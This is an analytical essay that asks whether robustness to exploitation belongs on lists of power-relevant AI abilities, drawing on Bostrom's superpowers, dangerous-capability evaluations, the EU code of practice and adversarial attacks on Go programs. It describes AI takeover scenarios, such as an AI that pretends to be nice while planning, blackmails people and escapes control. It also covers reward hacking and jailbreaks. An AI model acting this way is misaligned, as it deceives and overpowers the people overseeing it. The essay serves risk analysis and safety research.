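# Should robustness to exploitation count among the abilities that could give an AI power?

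## What lists of power-relevant AI abilities contain

Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI have listed abilities that could let a system gain power over money, computers or people, and in the extreme case over humanity's future. The lists differ in length and purpose, but most of their entries describe peak skill: how well a system plans, persuades, breaks into networks or designs weapons. Such entries can leave out how easily a system can be exploited. A Go program may beat every professional it plays and still lose repeatedly to an amateur who has learned one weakness in its play. "Superhuman at Go" would be an accurate description of the program's ability, but someone predicting the result of its next game would also need to know who the opponent was.

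People have compiled lists of power-relevant AI abilities for different purposes. A list's purpose partly determines whether it should also record how badly a system does against an opponent who has searched for its weaknesses.

### The basic terms

Average-case skill is how well a system performs against the opponents or tasks it ordinarily meets. Robustness (short for worst-case robustness) is how well it performs against an adversary, a person or program that is trying to find and use its weaknesses. An exploit is a repeatable way to make a particular system fail, and it may not work against anyone else. Game theorists define some of these terms exactly, but the plain meanings are enough to understand the lists.

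Suppose a goalkeeper saves three penalties in ten over a season, a good record. A rival coach notices on film that she always dives to her right when the kicker pauses in the run-up. From then on, every kicker on that team pauses and shoots to her left, and she saves none of their penalties. She still saves three in ten against kickers who haven't seen the film, so her average-case skill hasn't changed. In this example, the coach is the adversary, the pause is the exploit, and her robustness is her record against the kickers who know about it.

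The goalkeeper's average for the season doesn't reveal the problem, because ordinary kickers rarely pause. The exploit also doesn't show who is the better footballer, since pausing takes no great talent and doesn't work against other goalkeepers. How much damage it does depends on whether anybody has film of her, how long the opposing coach spends studying it, and how soon she notices and stops diving. Bad luck is different. She may concede a goal because the pitch is wet, but that doesn't involve an opponent studying her for weaknesses.

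### Bostrom's six superpowers

The best-known list comes from chapter 6 of *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He names six skills, which he calls superpowers, that he thought would matter most if a machine far more intelligent than any human tried to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a post from an online group that read the book chapter by chapter in 2014, summarizes how he thought each skill would be useful.

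| Superpower | What an AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising its own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support, steering what people do |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping human control |
| Technology research | Building military force, surveillance or space transport |
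| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the takeover |

An AI would not need all six at the start. Bostrom thought it could use some of them to acquire the rest. For example, an AI that was very good at AI research could give itself social skills. He illustrated the list with a scenario by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. The AI works out how proteins fold, which lets it design DNA whose products will do a chosen chemical job. It emails the sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order, then pays, blackmails or fools somebody on the internet into receiving the vials and mixing them. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine that accepts further instructions, and the AI uses this to build better ones. In Bostrom's account, the AI uses its technology research superpower for the first and last steps. He says that getting someone to mix the vials takes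 no more than human ability, since people talk gullible strangers into things every day.

In the vocabulary above, the person with the vials has the weakness. Hacking is largely a search for exploits in software, and much of social manipulation is a search for exploits in people, so two of the six superpowers are skills at being an adversary. The list has no entry for the AI's own resistance to an adversary. The closest is the phrase about overcoming opposition in the strategizing entry, but that describes a result and doesn't distinguish a system that is strong on average from one that is hard to exploit.

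Bostrom's definition of a "superpower" does take opponents into account, because it is relative. An AI has the hacking superpower only if it is highly skilled relative to the computer security experts it faces. For strategizing, the comparison is with its strategic rivals, and for social manipulation, it is with the people the AI wants to influence. Bostrom set a harder standard for intelligence amplification, technology research and economic productivity, in which the AI must be substantially ahead of the rest of the world combined. (*Superintelligence 8* gives the harder standard for all six.) He concluded that only one agent at a time can hold a given superpower.

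Bostrom's definition would cover robustness if "excels" meant winning against any opponent, prepared or not. An AI that experts could reliably trip up would then have no hacking superpower. His wording allows that reading, but he does not spell it out, and his examples compare one side's skill with the other's. Such a comparison can miss a lack of robustness, since the Go program is far more skilled than the amateur by any ordinary rating and still loses to him.

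Bostrom could stop there because, elsewhere in the chapter, he separates power over nature from power over other agents and argues that an agent without competitors needs surprisingly little ability. Above a certain minimum, which he calls the wise-singleton sustainability threshold, such an agent can plan a safe course and acquire whatever it lacks along the way. A singleton is a political structure that is well coordinated internally and has no external opponents, and a wise one is patient and careful about existential risks, meaning threats to its survival or its long-term future. A set of capabilities passes the threshold if a wise singleton with those capabilities could colonize and rebuild a large part of the reachable universe, provided it faced no intelligent opposition. Bostrom thinks this threshold is low. Present-day humanity has enough ability to pass it, and he suggests that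 one could even argue the same for people with stone axes.

The proviso excludes adversaries by definition, so robustness to exploitation cannot affect whether a system passes. Bostrom does consider accidental failure in this setting. He describes self-copying space probes that proofread their software and use error-correcting code to keep random mutations from reaching the next generation. Robustness to exploitation starts to matter when other agents are present, which is also when Bostrom says relative capability starts to matter.

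### What his readers added

The 2014 reading group asked its members to name strategically important narrow skills that Bostrom had missed, and nobody proposed resistance to exploitation. One member suggested research into new physics, which would mostly speed up technology but might, in an extreme case, let a system manipulate matter without purpose-built hardware or escape confinement. Another used a neuroscience handbook to list fifteen human faculties, including lust, dreaming, proprioception, language processing and the simulation of future events, and left others to work out why any of them would be strategically important.

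In a separate thread of the same discussion, one member worried about a trading program becoming so good that it gathered trillions of dollars. Another replied that the world would never tolerate this. Governments would shut the electronic exchanges, the member argued, and anyone who wanted shares would have to turn up in person and sign on paper. Closing an exchange is not an exploit, since it would work just as well against a trading program with no flaws. Still, the reply shows that trading skill is a poor guide to who would win once the losing side can do something other than trade.

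*Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objected to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom had compared the gap between a supercomputer and a person to that between a person and a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if the gap were more like the one between an elephant and a mouse.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a forum post from December 2018, questions Bostrom's list of six superpowers. It argues that he uses "intelligence" in three senses: the ability to do nearly every cognitive task that humans can do, a single measurable quantity rather like IQ, and skill at prediction and planning. In the first sense, it is reasonable to expect an intelligent system to have all six superpowers, because a system that beats humans at nearly everything will also beat them at hacking and persuasion. But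 a system skilled only at prediction and planning might well be unable to use language competently, do science or manipulate people. One commenter replied that a few features of the human mind may account for nearly all of our reasoning ability, in which case improving those features would improve every ability.

This disagreement affects how much it matters when a list omits an ability. If a few underlying factors drive every skill, the listed abilities are examples from which a reader can infer the rest. The omission matters more if skills can develop separately, because then nobody has checked the missing ability. The Go program is some evidence that they can, at least in narrow systems, since its great strength in ordinary play evidently did not make it resistant to exploitation. But it is one kind of program playing one game, and Bostrom was writing about a machine with much wider abilities.

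### Nine dangerous capabilities

By 2023 language models were in wide use, and developers needed these lists to know what to test for before releasing a model. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed dangerous capability evaluations, which measure what a model could do to cause extreme harm, and alignment evaluations, which measure its propensity to do it. The team included people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes. Parts of the paper's table of nine dangerous capabilities resemble Bostrom's list, restated for engineers.

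Cyber-offense comes first and covers finding vulnerabilities, writing code that exploits them and evading detection once inside a network. Deception and persuasion follow. Political strategy is the planning and social insight an actor needs to gain influence when many parties are involved. Weapons acquisition includes helping to build new weapons, such as biological ones. AI development means building new AI systems or adapting existing ones to dangerous tasks. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge that it is a model and its ability to tell whether it is being trained, tested or deployed. Self-proliferation is a model's ability to break out of its environment, earn money, buy computing power and run other AI systems on it.

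The remaining entry, long-horizon planning, comes closest to robustness. A model with this capability can carry out plans with many steps and adapt them sensibly to unexpected obstacles or adversaries. Adapting is one defence against an exploit, as when the goalkeeper notices the pause and stops diving. But a planner that recovers from most surprises may still never recover from a particular one, and a test that uses ordinary surprises is unlikely to reveal it.

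Shevlane and colleagues discuss resistance to attack under other headings. They say alignment evaluations should check whether a model resists malicious users who are after its dangerous capabilities. They also suggest testing whether it resists a user who tries to build it into an autonomous agent with harmful goals. They mention robustness by name only when discussing a risk they set aside, that of models doing important jobs incompetently, for which they consider existing tests of accuracy and robustness the most relevant tools.

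The placement makes sense given what the paper catalogues. It describes most of the nine capabilities as offensive, useful for gaining influence or threatening security. A weakness in a model is harmful when a criminal uses it to talk a chatbot into helping with a weapon, but useful to a defender trying to stop a hostile AI. The paper's remarks on resistance concern the criminal, so resistance counts as a safety feature and belongs with good behaviour. A list of what makes an AI formidable in a contest would have to count the same resistance as a source of power.

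One of the early tests in the paper also shows how an ability score can depend on an unprepared opponent. In a Google DeepMind game called "Make-me-say", a language model has to get a human partner who doesn't know about the game to say a word chosen in advance. A high score is fair evidence that the model can manipulate ordinary people, who seldom expect this kind of trick. It doesn't show how the model would do against a partner who knows the rules and is watching for the trick, let alone one who has studied how this particular model plays.

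The paper offers a rule of thumb that runs into the same difficulty. Developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that its aims are bad. But whether its capabilities are sufficient depends on who is defending and what they know about the model. The paper concedes part of this in its list of the limits of testing, where it notes that risk depends on the world as well as the model, and that human civilization might turn out less resilient than people expected. Defenders might also turn out more resilient than expected if they had found a reliable exploit. The rule is probably right to ignore that possibility as a precaution, because nobody should release a dangerous model in the hope that its victims will find a flaw in time, but this makes it less useful for forecasting who would win.

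### The European code of practice

The clearest example of a list that separates vulnerabilities from capabilities comes from regulation. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts had drafted over nine months. Its chapter on the most advanced models has an appendix on possible sources of large-scale risk (Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*). The drafters expected the chapter's obligations to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The code is voluntary, and companies may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, the law behind it (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

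The appendix names fourteen capabilities, and resistance to attack is not among them. Several also appear in the earlier lists: offensive hacking, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), manipulation and deception, long-range planning, evasion of human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, and the automation of AI research. The appendix also includes a model's ability to reason about itself, including whether it is being evaluated, and more general capabilities such as operating autonomously, learning new tasks, using tools, handling images and sound as well as text, and controlling physical systems. The last item is a catch-all for capabilities that could cause serious and lasting infringements of fundamental rights.

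The code then lists ten "propensities", which it defines as inclinations or tendencies. They include "lack of performance reliability", a tendency to make things up, discriminatory bias and lawlessness. A third group covers affordances (roughly, what a model's setup and surroundings allow it to do) and other sources of risk. It includes "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails", meaning that an attacker can strip away the protections that keep a model from helping with dangerous requests. Vulnerability to theft of the model and the balance between offence and defence are separate items in this group. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also highlights that the code requires providers to examine propensities and affordances as well as capabilities.

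So the code does list a form of susceptibility to adversaries, but separately from capabilities. The item describes a loss of restraint. Removing a model's guardrails makes it more dangerous in the attacker's hands, and nothing suggests that it makes the model worse at anything. A hacking system that defenders can always lure into a decoy network, where it wastes its time, has a different kind of flaw. The system has offensive cyber capability by any standard test, and its guardrails are irrelevant. The only listed item that obviously fits this flaw is "lack of performance reliability", but that phrase would also cover random breakdowns, and it doesn't mention anyone provoking them. The code's lists are explicitly non-exhaustive, so a company could add such an item on its own initiative.

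The code's glossary describes adversaries more precisely than its list of capabilities does. It defines a class of outside attackers as roughly equal to ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to a million euros on one operation, with attack infrastructure already in place but no prior access to the target. Measuring robustness would require a description like this, since an exploit that costs a million euros to find is a smaller weakness than one that takes an afternoon. However, the attackers in the code target an organisation, and the model is one of the things they might steal from it.

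### *AI 2027*

AI 2027, a detailed 2025 scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, covers attack and defence in a supplement, the *Security Forecast*, which draws partly on anonymous polls of security professionals. One part of the supplement estimates how secure the leading American and Chinese AI projects will be, and another estimates how good AI systems will become at hacking and cyberwarfare. The forecast thus treats skill at attack as an ability of the AI, and protection against attack as a matter for the organisation that runs it. This division has no category for flaws in the AI's own play that a human opponent could learn and exploit.

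The supplement also estimates how likely an AI would be to succeed if it tried to gain root (full administrative) control of the servers it runs on. Unlike a skill level, this chance depends on a particular opponent, the security staff of the company that built the AI. They can examine and test it at leisure beforehand, so few opponents would be better placed to know its weaknesses. A forecaster estimating this chance has to assume something about how many weaknesses the staff have found and how reliably they could exploit them, even if hacking is the only skill the forecaster lists.

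## The view that robustness deserves its own entry

A forecaster who has to guess how many weaknesses a system has, and how easily its opponents could use them, would be glad of a list that recorded this. The researchers who come closest to arguing for such a list work at FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, California. They argue about whether people can make AI systems robust and what follows for safety if they can't. They do not discuss Bostrom's superpowers or any other list of power-relevant abilities, so the step from their work to a new entry is an application of their argument. It runs as follows:

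1. In a contest, opponents choose how to play, and they will choose whatever the system handles worst.
2. A system's robustness can lag well behind its average-case skill.
3. A list of peak skills therefore overstates what the system can win.

### Opponents who choose their play

An average can hide a rare weakness, as the goalkeeper's did. A system that plays very well except in one situation out of a thousand wins 99.9% of its games against opponents who reach that situation only by chance, but none against an opponent who can force it every time.

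The best-known weakness of KataGo, a leading Go program, is that it misjudges certain groups of stones that form a large ring. David Wu, who wrote the program, estimated in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post from early 2023, that such rings arise naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. He explained that a simple but faulty way of counting works almost everywhere else, so ordinary training did little to teach the program the correct one.

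How much work it takes to find the bad situation depends on the adversary's resources. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), FAR.AI's researchers single out computing power and information. An adversary may have only a rough idea of how the target works, may be able to send it queries and see the answers, or may have its complete code and weights (the numbers that training produced). The researchers warn against relying on secrecy, because people have carried out many successful attacks without seeing inside the target.

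An exploit can also last longer against a machine than against a person. A commenter on *human beats sota go ai by learning an adversarial policy*, a forum discussion of a person's victory over a leading Go program, attributed this to memory. Human experts who lose to a new trick remember it or hear about it, so it stops working, while a fixed program keeps losing to it. Its developer can retrain it, but until then every copy has the same weakness.

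### Why robustness might lag behind skill

The FAR.AI team disagreed with a common assumption among safety researchers that robustness would develop on its own as AI systems became more capable and general. They wrote that, to their knowledge, no machine-learning system that solved a non-trivial problem had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. In their view, the defences that remained unbroken had not yet faced a concerted effort to break them.

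That division makes the claim hard to refute, since any defence that hasn't been broken can be classed as untested. The claim also concerns whether an attack exists, while a rival in a contest would want to know what resources the attack requires. The comparison with ordinary software in FAR.AI's essay is more useful on this point. Most software has flaws too, but security has improved enough that few attackers could find a way to take over a major operating system remotely. The researchers wrote that exploiting a machine-learning system, by contrast, was often "alarmingly easy".

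Image recognition has one of the longest records. In 2013 researchers described changes to a picture, too small for people to notice, that made a program mislabel it. DensePure, a leading defence in 2022, could guarantee correct labels for 77.8% of the pictures in a standard test if the attacker made only a very small change. With a change three times as large, still invisible to people, the figure fell to 54.6%, below the 62% that AlexNet, a program from 2012, had managed on unaltered pictures. DensePure also lost some ordinary accuracy, labelling 84% of unaltered pictures correctly, a level that undefended programs had reached four years earlier. The FAR.AI team called this loss a "robustness tax" and suggested that the most capable systems at any time may be especially vulnerable, presumably because their builders haven't given up accuracy for robustness.

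Image programs might have been exploitable because they weren't good enough yet. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, chose Go partly because its best programs play far better than people, and because they expected such programs to be unusually hard to exploit. A Go program trains only to beat an opponent, and it looks ahead before each move. Yet the researchers found that weak adversaries could beat programs of this strength, and concluded that robustness would need a dedicated effort. Tseng, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Board*, found that new attacks overcame three kinds of defence, and inferred that robustness would be even harder to achieve in more complicated settings. That seems plausible, although systems in other settings can sometimes decline a task or ask somebody to check something suspicious, which a Go program can't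 do.

The FAR.AI team also gave evidence against this view, writing that greater capability often improves robustness and that many failures look like incompetence that better systems might outgrow. *Safetywashing* (2024), a paper about whether safety benchmarks measure progress in safety, warns against settling the matter by general reflection. It lists as dubious both the argument that optical illusions show intelligence doesn't guarantee robustness and the opposite argument that scaling up AI will solve robustness automatically. The warning concerns whether robustness is a useful area for safety research, but it applies here too. The Go results show that robustness can lag behind skill, but people would have to measure how far it lags in the systems that might seek power.

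### Three futures for robustness

The FAR.AI researchers gave subjective probabilities for whether the problem would still exist when transformative AI arrived, meaning AI powerful enough to change society on a very large scale.

| When people solve robustness | Probability | Main reasons for expecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Before transformative AI | 20% | A new algorithm, or gradual progress alongside capability |
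| After transformative AI | 45% | Far more money for the problem, and AI systems that help with the research |
| Never | 35% | Advances in machine learning help attackers as well as defenders |

The researchers offered cryptography as a precedent for the middle case. Codebreakers defeated one cipher after another for centuries. The Data Encryption Standard appeared in 1975 and was broken in 1999. Its successor, adopted in 2001, has so far survived close study, and defenders now have the advantage. The researchers used people as the precedent for the pessimistic case. Humans evolved among other humans who wanted to manipulate them, yet cults still persuade some people to give up their possessions and occasionally their lives.

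The second and third rows add up to an 80% chance that the first transformative systems will be exploitable. This is the more relevant figure for a list of what an early AI would need to gain power. Only the 35% supports a permanent entry, since in the middle case the entry would eventually become obsolete. The definition of "solved" is also lenient, requiring only that nobody could practically exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe. A system could meet it and still be exploited in many less serious ways.

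These figures are guesses from March 2023, and Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, has since changed his mind about part of the problem. In July 2024, in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, he saw little chance of soon fixing jailbreaks (prompts that get a chatbot to provide what its makers trained it to withhold) if researchers couldn't fix similar flaws in Go-playing AIs. In November 2025, in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, he reported that jailbreaks that work across many requests still defeated leading models within a week of testing. By 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, he thought defenders with the right technology had the advantage in stopping language models from giving sustained help with harmful requests. Preventing that kind of misuse is a narrower task than beating a prepared rival, so his change of mind is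 a reason to trust the 2023 figures less, but it doesn't show what should replace them.

### What an exploitable system might fail to win

In 2023, FAR.AI worried mainly about the tools people use to control AI. Developers often train a powerful system with the help of a second one, such as a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. The powerful system learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. If the reward model has a weakness, the powerful system tends to learn to exploit it, earning high scores for bad behaviour. This can happen without ill will, because the training procedure itself can be the adversary. A developer who checked only how often the reward model agreed with human judges on ordinary answers could miss the problem.

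The researchers' secondary worry, which bears more directly on power, was that an AI with good aims might be unable to restrain bad actors, including other AIs, if they could exploit it. The researchers expected a highly capable system to attract attackers with the resources of a state. FAR.AI's essay describes a world in which nobody solves robustness, and AI systems frequently exploit one another or hold back because they fear retaliation or have agreed not to attack. A system that its rivals could not exploit would have a large advantage in such a world, and a list of peak skills would not show that advantage. This is probably the best reason for giving robustness its own entry.

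A reader who commented on the essay reached a similar conclusion by considering how people could use exploits against dangerous AIs. Solving robustness, the reader argued, would let those AIs harden themselves. For example, an AI that had secretly broken into a server might struggle to hide this from people who knew how to jailbreak it. The reader also imagined armies designing camouflage to confuse the vision systems of enemy robots, but thought that fighting off a robot army this way was implausible. The reader still guessed that solving robustness would do more good than harm.

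One of the essay's authors agreed that weaknesses in a powerful system can be useful to the people testing it. But he expected transformative systems to improve themselves until they became robust, if robustness is achievable in practice. The period in which an AI is both dangerous and exploitable might then be quite short. Both sides of the exchange agree that robustness makes an AI stronger, but the author's reply also gives a reason to think a sufficiently able system would acquire it without help.

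How much a system's peak skills overstate its chances depends on whether its opponents find an exploit in time. The Go researchers could query KataGo on any position while training their adversary. The company that built a hostile AI might have similar access. A government or rival firm that first encountered the system during a crisis probably would not, and a weakness that such an opponent hadn't discovered would be of little use to it.

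### The dispute over the word "superhuman"

The Go results also started an argument about what it means to win. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* originally described Go as "unsolved", but readers objected that a game is solved when someone has worked out the result of perfect play. Its author then chose the present title, arguing that strong amateurs could beat the best programs by following a set of instructions.

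One commenter found the framing misleading because the humans had carried out a strategy that another program discovered, using an estimated 7 to 14% as much computing as went into training KataGo. The author replied that this was ordinary preparation. Anyone preparing to play the chess grandmaster Magnus Carlsen would study his games with a computer and use any refutation it found of an opening he liked. If a friend had found the winning line instead, nobody would say that the friend had beaten Carlsen. The author argued that players win by knowing things their opponents don't, no matter where they learned them.

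The commenter then imagined a player who could query a simulated Carlsen millions of times and train a program to beat it. The commenter thought that, at some level of computer help, the human is no longer the one playing. The author disagreed, because a player can't memorise every line and has to learn general ideas and apply them at the board, just as if a human coach had taught them. The author made an exception for a case where the computer discovered that two odd opening moves gave Carlsen a stroke and left him playing at random. The author thought using them wouldn't really count as beating him because the trick is so simple, however strong the computer that found it.

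For predicting who will win, the post's author has the better argument. A rival who badly wants to beat an AI will use whatever preparation is available, and a trick can win the game even if it is too simple to count as skill. The commenter's point matters more for judging who plays better Go, and it is also a reminder that someone has to supply the resources to search for such a trick.

Gleave told Scientific American in 2024 that he had wrestled with whether "superhuman" still made sense, and that his team had started to say "typically superhuman". Wu described strong Go programs as "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases". Both phrases keep the claim about skill but limit it. Someone compiling a list of superpowers could do the same without adding a seventh.

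## The view that enough ability already includes robustness

Adding robustness to Bostrom's list of six abilities would be unnecessary if those six already covered it, or if an AI capable enough to have them would have no exploitable flaws left. The first claim depends on what "strategizing" and "hacking" mean, while the second is a prediction about very capable machines.

### Robustness as part of strategizing

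Bostrom's strategizing superpower includes overcoming opposition, and intelligent opponents look for weaknesses. A general who always retreats along the same road is a poor strategist, however clever his attacks, because the enemy will eventually be waiting there. By this reasoning, an AI that any prepared rival could exploit would lack the strategizing superpower.

Bostrom's takeover scenario fits this view. As *Superintelligence 8* summarizes it, the AI secretly makes a robust long-term plan while pretending to be nice. It may then start acting openly by killing the humans. An AI that managed this would give its opponents little time to study it, so some of its flaws might never matter.

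The hacking entry also supports the argument, because an AI is itself software, and one that excels at finding flaws in software could examine itself. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* suggests that a system's inside knowledge of its own weaknesses would make it better placed to exploit itself than other systems of similar ability. The paper adds that recognising an exploit could be easier than inventing one, so a system might fend off attacks that it could never have devised.

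But if strategizing covers everything that helps to overcome opposition, it also covers hacking and persuasion, which Bostrom lists separately. Separate entries make sense if an AI can plan well but hack badly. For the same reason, robustness would merit its own entry if an AI can plan well and still be easy to exploit.

Self-examination may also miss important flaws. Hackers usually look for places where a program does something its authors didn't intend. A learned mistake can be harder to spot, because the code may run as written while the system misjudges the situation. A system that reviews its plans with the same faulty judgement that produced them will tend to approve them. KataGo learned by playing against itself, so its usual opponent shared its mistake about rings of stones and didn't try to exploit it.

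An AI that is good at strategy might foresee this problem and train a separate program to look for its weaknesses, as the Go researchers did. So an AI could use strategizing and hacking to make itself robust. A forecaster would still need to know whether it had done so and how well that had worked.

### Yudkowsky's efficient agent

Yudkowsky's idea of an efficient agent is the most exact form of the prediction that flaws vanish as ability grows. The entry *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, defines an agent as efficient relative to you within a domain if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict. The agent can still be wrong in ways you can't predict.

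An agent is epistemically efficient if you cannot predict whether its estimates will be too high or too low. Even a superintelligence would not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star. But if you had reason to expect its estimate to be 10% too high, the same reasoning would be available to the superintelligence, and it would already have lowered the estimate.

An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if its strategy always achieves at least as much, judged by its own preferences, as the best strategy you can think of. Suppose somebody claims that an AI that wants paperclips would follow plan X, and you can think of a plan Y that you expect to make more paperclips. If the AI is efficient relative to you, it probably wouldn't choose X. If it does, then either Y has a flaw you missed or X will turn out better than you expected.

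Both kinds of efficiency require breadth. The agent has to be able to learn a model of the world at least as accurate as any you could use, and to consider every useful strategy you could consider. If the truth sometimes lay among ideas that you could consider but the agent couldn't, you could out-predict it. Exploits often work this way, by putting the system in a situation its reasoning doesn't cover.

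Yudkowsky mainly compares epistemic efficiency to the market in heavily traded shares. He thinks that anyone who claims to predict 10% changes in the price of large American companies, reliably and a month ahead, is mistaken, although the market can be wrong, since share prices sometimes fall sharply. He and Nate Soares explain the mechanism in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If one hedge fund learned of a reason why Nintendo was worth more than its share price, it would rush to buy, pushing the price up until there was no more profit to make. They wish economists had spoken of "inexploitable prices" rather than efficient markets. They concede that people occasionally beat the market, as some of their friends did by predicting how the COVID lockdowns would affect shares.

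The mechanism that corrects market prices has no obvious counterpart in an AI. A trader can't profit from a mispriced share without trading, and the trade helps correct the price. An adversary who experiments on a private copy of an AI can find an error without the original learning anything, and can save it for when it will do the most damage. The claim about markets also concerns people who use public information. Someone who knows about an unannounced merger can predict a share price quite well, and months of private experiments on an AI would give an adversary a similar advantage.

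Markets can't illustrate instrumental efficiency, because they set prices and don't choose plans. Yudkowsky points out that nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars to get a market to design a nuclear plant at least as good as any a human could propose. He uses a modern chess program as his example instead. He says players should regard the program as efficient and assume its strange moves are good, unless they are International Grandmasters with hours to think about the game.

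The gap in skill has to be large for ability to include robustness. *If Anyone Builds It* contrasts two opponents. A moderately better opponent usually beats you but sometimes makes a blunder, which you correctly recognize. The other is so much better than you that when one of its moves looks bad, you doubt your own analysis.

Yudkowsky says that instrumentally efficient agents are unknown "outside of very limited domains", such as tic-tac-toe, where perfect players exist. He wrote that even when a chess program was far stronger than any human, its apparent mistakes could still be real ones. He also thinks that corporations don't qualify. A company's share price often jumps when it fires its chief executive or corrects some other mistake that many investors had recognised for years. The mistake persisted because those investors had no way to make money by correcting it.

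### A proof that superintelligence has no predictable errors

A reader who commented on Arbital's entry offered a proof that a superintelligence must be efficient at every task. It works by contradiction:

1. Assume that an AI will not knowingly stay biased. If it knew about a bias, it would correct it.
2. Assume that a superintelligence is, by definition, better than humans at predicting the errors that remain in its own predictions.
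3. Now suppose that it makes some error that humans can predict.
4. By the second assumption, the superintelligence can predict this error too.
5. By the first assumption, it would already have corrected the error, so the error in step 3 cannot exist.

The proof depends mostly on the second assumption. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* defines a superintelligence as a system that performs strictly better than any human on every cognitive problem. If finding flaws in the system counts as one of those problems, the definition already includes a good deal of robustness. The proof then has little bearing on a system that is superb at hacking, persuasion and planning, but whose ability to find its own mistakes nobody has compared with its adversaries' ability to find them.

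Even with that definition, step 4 has a gap. Suppose an expert proofreader finds 95 of the 100 misprints in a book, and her assistant finds 60. She is better at the task, but one of his 60 may be among the five she missed. Similarly, a superintelligence could be better than any human at predicting its own errors and still miss one that a human would catch. The proof works only if the superintelligence can predict every error that any human can predict, which is very close to the conclusion it is supposed to establish.

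Yudkowsky's remark about the hydrogen atoms suggests a way to close the gap, since a superintelligence could follow whatever line of thought had led the human to the error. But it would have to do so before the contest, and for every line of thought an adversary might try, while the adversary needs only one that works. Adversaries may also have programs to search for it, and FAR.AI's researchers note that many methods for fooling a network are much simpler than the network itself. To be safe, the system has to search for its own errors at least as well as any dedicated adversary, even one with good tools and plenty of time.

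A search can also give false reassurance. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* cites a 2017 experiment by Papernot and colleagues on adversarial training, which trains a system on attacks against it so that it learns to resist them. The resulting networks withstood the usual methods of attack but remained highly vulnerable to inputs prepared against a different network. A system that tested itself only with the usual methods would have wrongly concluded that it was safe.

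The first assumption is easy to accept for numerical estimates, since anyone who knows that their guesses run 10% high can correct for it. A flaw in a skill can be harder to remove. After people had identified the weakness in Go programs, new attacks still got past three kinds of defence. The corporation is a different sort of counterexample, because the people who know about its mistake can't correct it. A system that can't repair a flaw may be able to work around it, perhaps by avoiding the situations in which it fails or asking another system to check its answer. But an adversary will try to create those situations, and may also have an exploit for the checker.

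A perfect tic-tac-toe player avoids these difficulties because it has no errors to find. In principle, a program could play most board games perfectly by working backwards from every possible ending, but this usually takes far too much computation. To find its own errors, a system in a more complex setting would need to inspect its code and weights, devote about as much computing power to the search as its adversaries could, and use methods that don't share its blind spots. It would then need to be able to retrain or redesign itself. The AI in Bostrom's scenario could plausibly do all this once its improvement came mainly from its own actions. A system with fixed weights depends on its developer for repairs, so its robustness depends partly on how thoroughly the developer searches for errors.

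### Whether better systems would outgrow their flaws

FAR.AI's researchers describe an argument, based more on evidence than on proof, that flaws will vanish because today's exploits mostly reveal incompetence. KataGo struggles with positions that need careful counting, and a system that really understood Go would count correctly. On this view, present machine learning produces only "a facsimile of intelligence", and transformative AI is probably decades away. When it arrives, it will be truly intelligent and many of these problems will disappear.

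The researchers found this view plausible in 2023 but were deeply uncertain. They wondered whether people have similar weaknesses that are just harder to find, since experiments on humans are expensive and nobody can read a brain the way a programmer can read a network's weights. They also replied that progress in machine learning helps attackers as well as defenders. They would be surprised if the systems of 2040 fell to attacks from 2020, but thought that attacks invented in the meantime might well work.

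Both sides could be right, because each known flaw may disappear as systems improve while adversaries with better tools keep finding new ones. Examining more positions before each move makes the Go program KataGo more capable, but it fixed only one of two weaknesses. One adversary won 99% of its games when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead, but lost once KataGo examined just 32 positions per move. Another adversary, which exploited rings of stones, still won 76% of its games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, although about 2,000 are enough for strongly superhuman play.

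The reply about attackers assumes that they benefit from the same progress. They might not if one AI pulled far ahead, and the FAR.AI team allows that a system with a decisive lead might defend itself against less capable adversaries. Bostrom had a similar case in mind, since his superpowers belong to an AI that far exceeds its rivals. It is therefore more reasonable to expect ability to bring robustness for an AI with an enormous lead than for one of several competing systems with similar tools.

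### Efficient relative to whom

A system is efficient only in relation to someone else, and *If Anyone Builds It* makes this explicit by calling the idea "relative efficiency". Magnus Carlsen is efficient relative to most chess players, who can't find better moves than his without help, but he isn't efficient relative to the chess program Stockfish. An ordinary player with Stockfish on a phone could point out Carlsen's mistakes.

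Preparation can have the same effect as a stronger program. KataGo is efficient relative to an amateur who knows nothing about its weakness, and that amateur would be right to assume that its odd-looking moves are good. If the amateur spends some weeks learning the attack, the program's treatment of rings becomes an error that the amateur can predict, even though KataGo hasn't changed. Calling KataGo efficient without saying relative to whom leaves out what a forecaster most needs to know.

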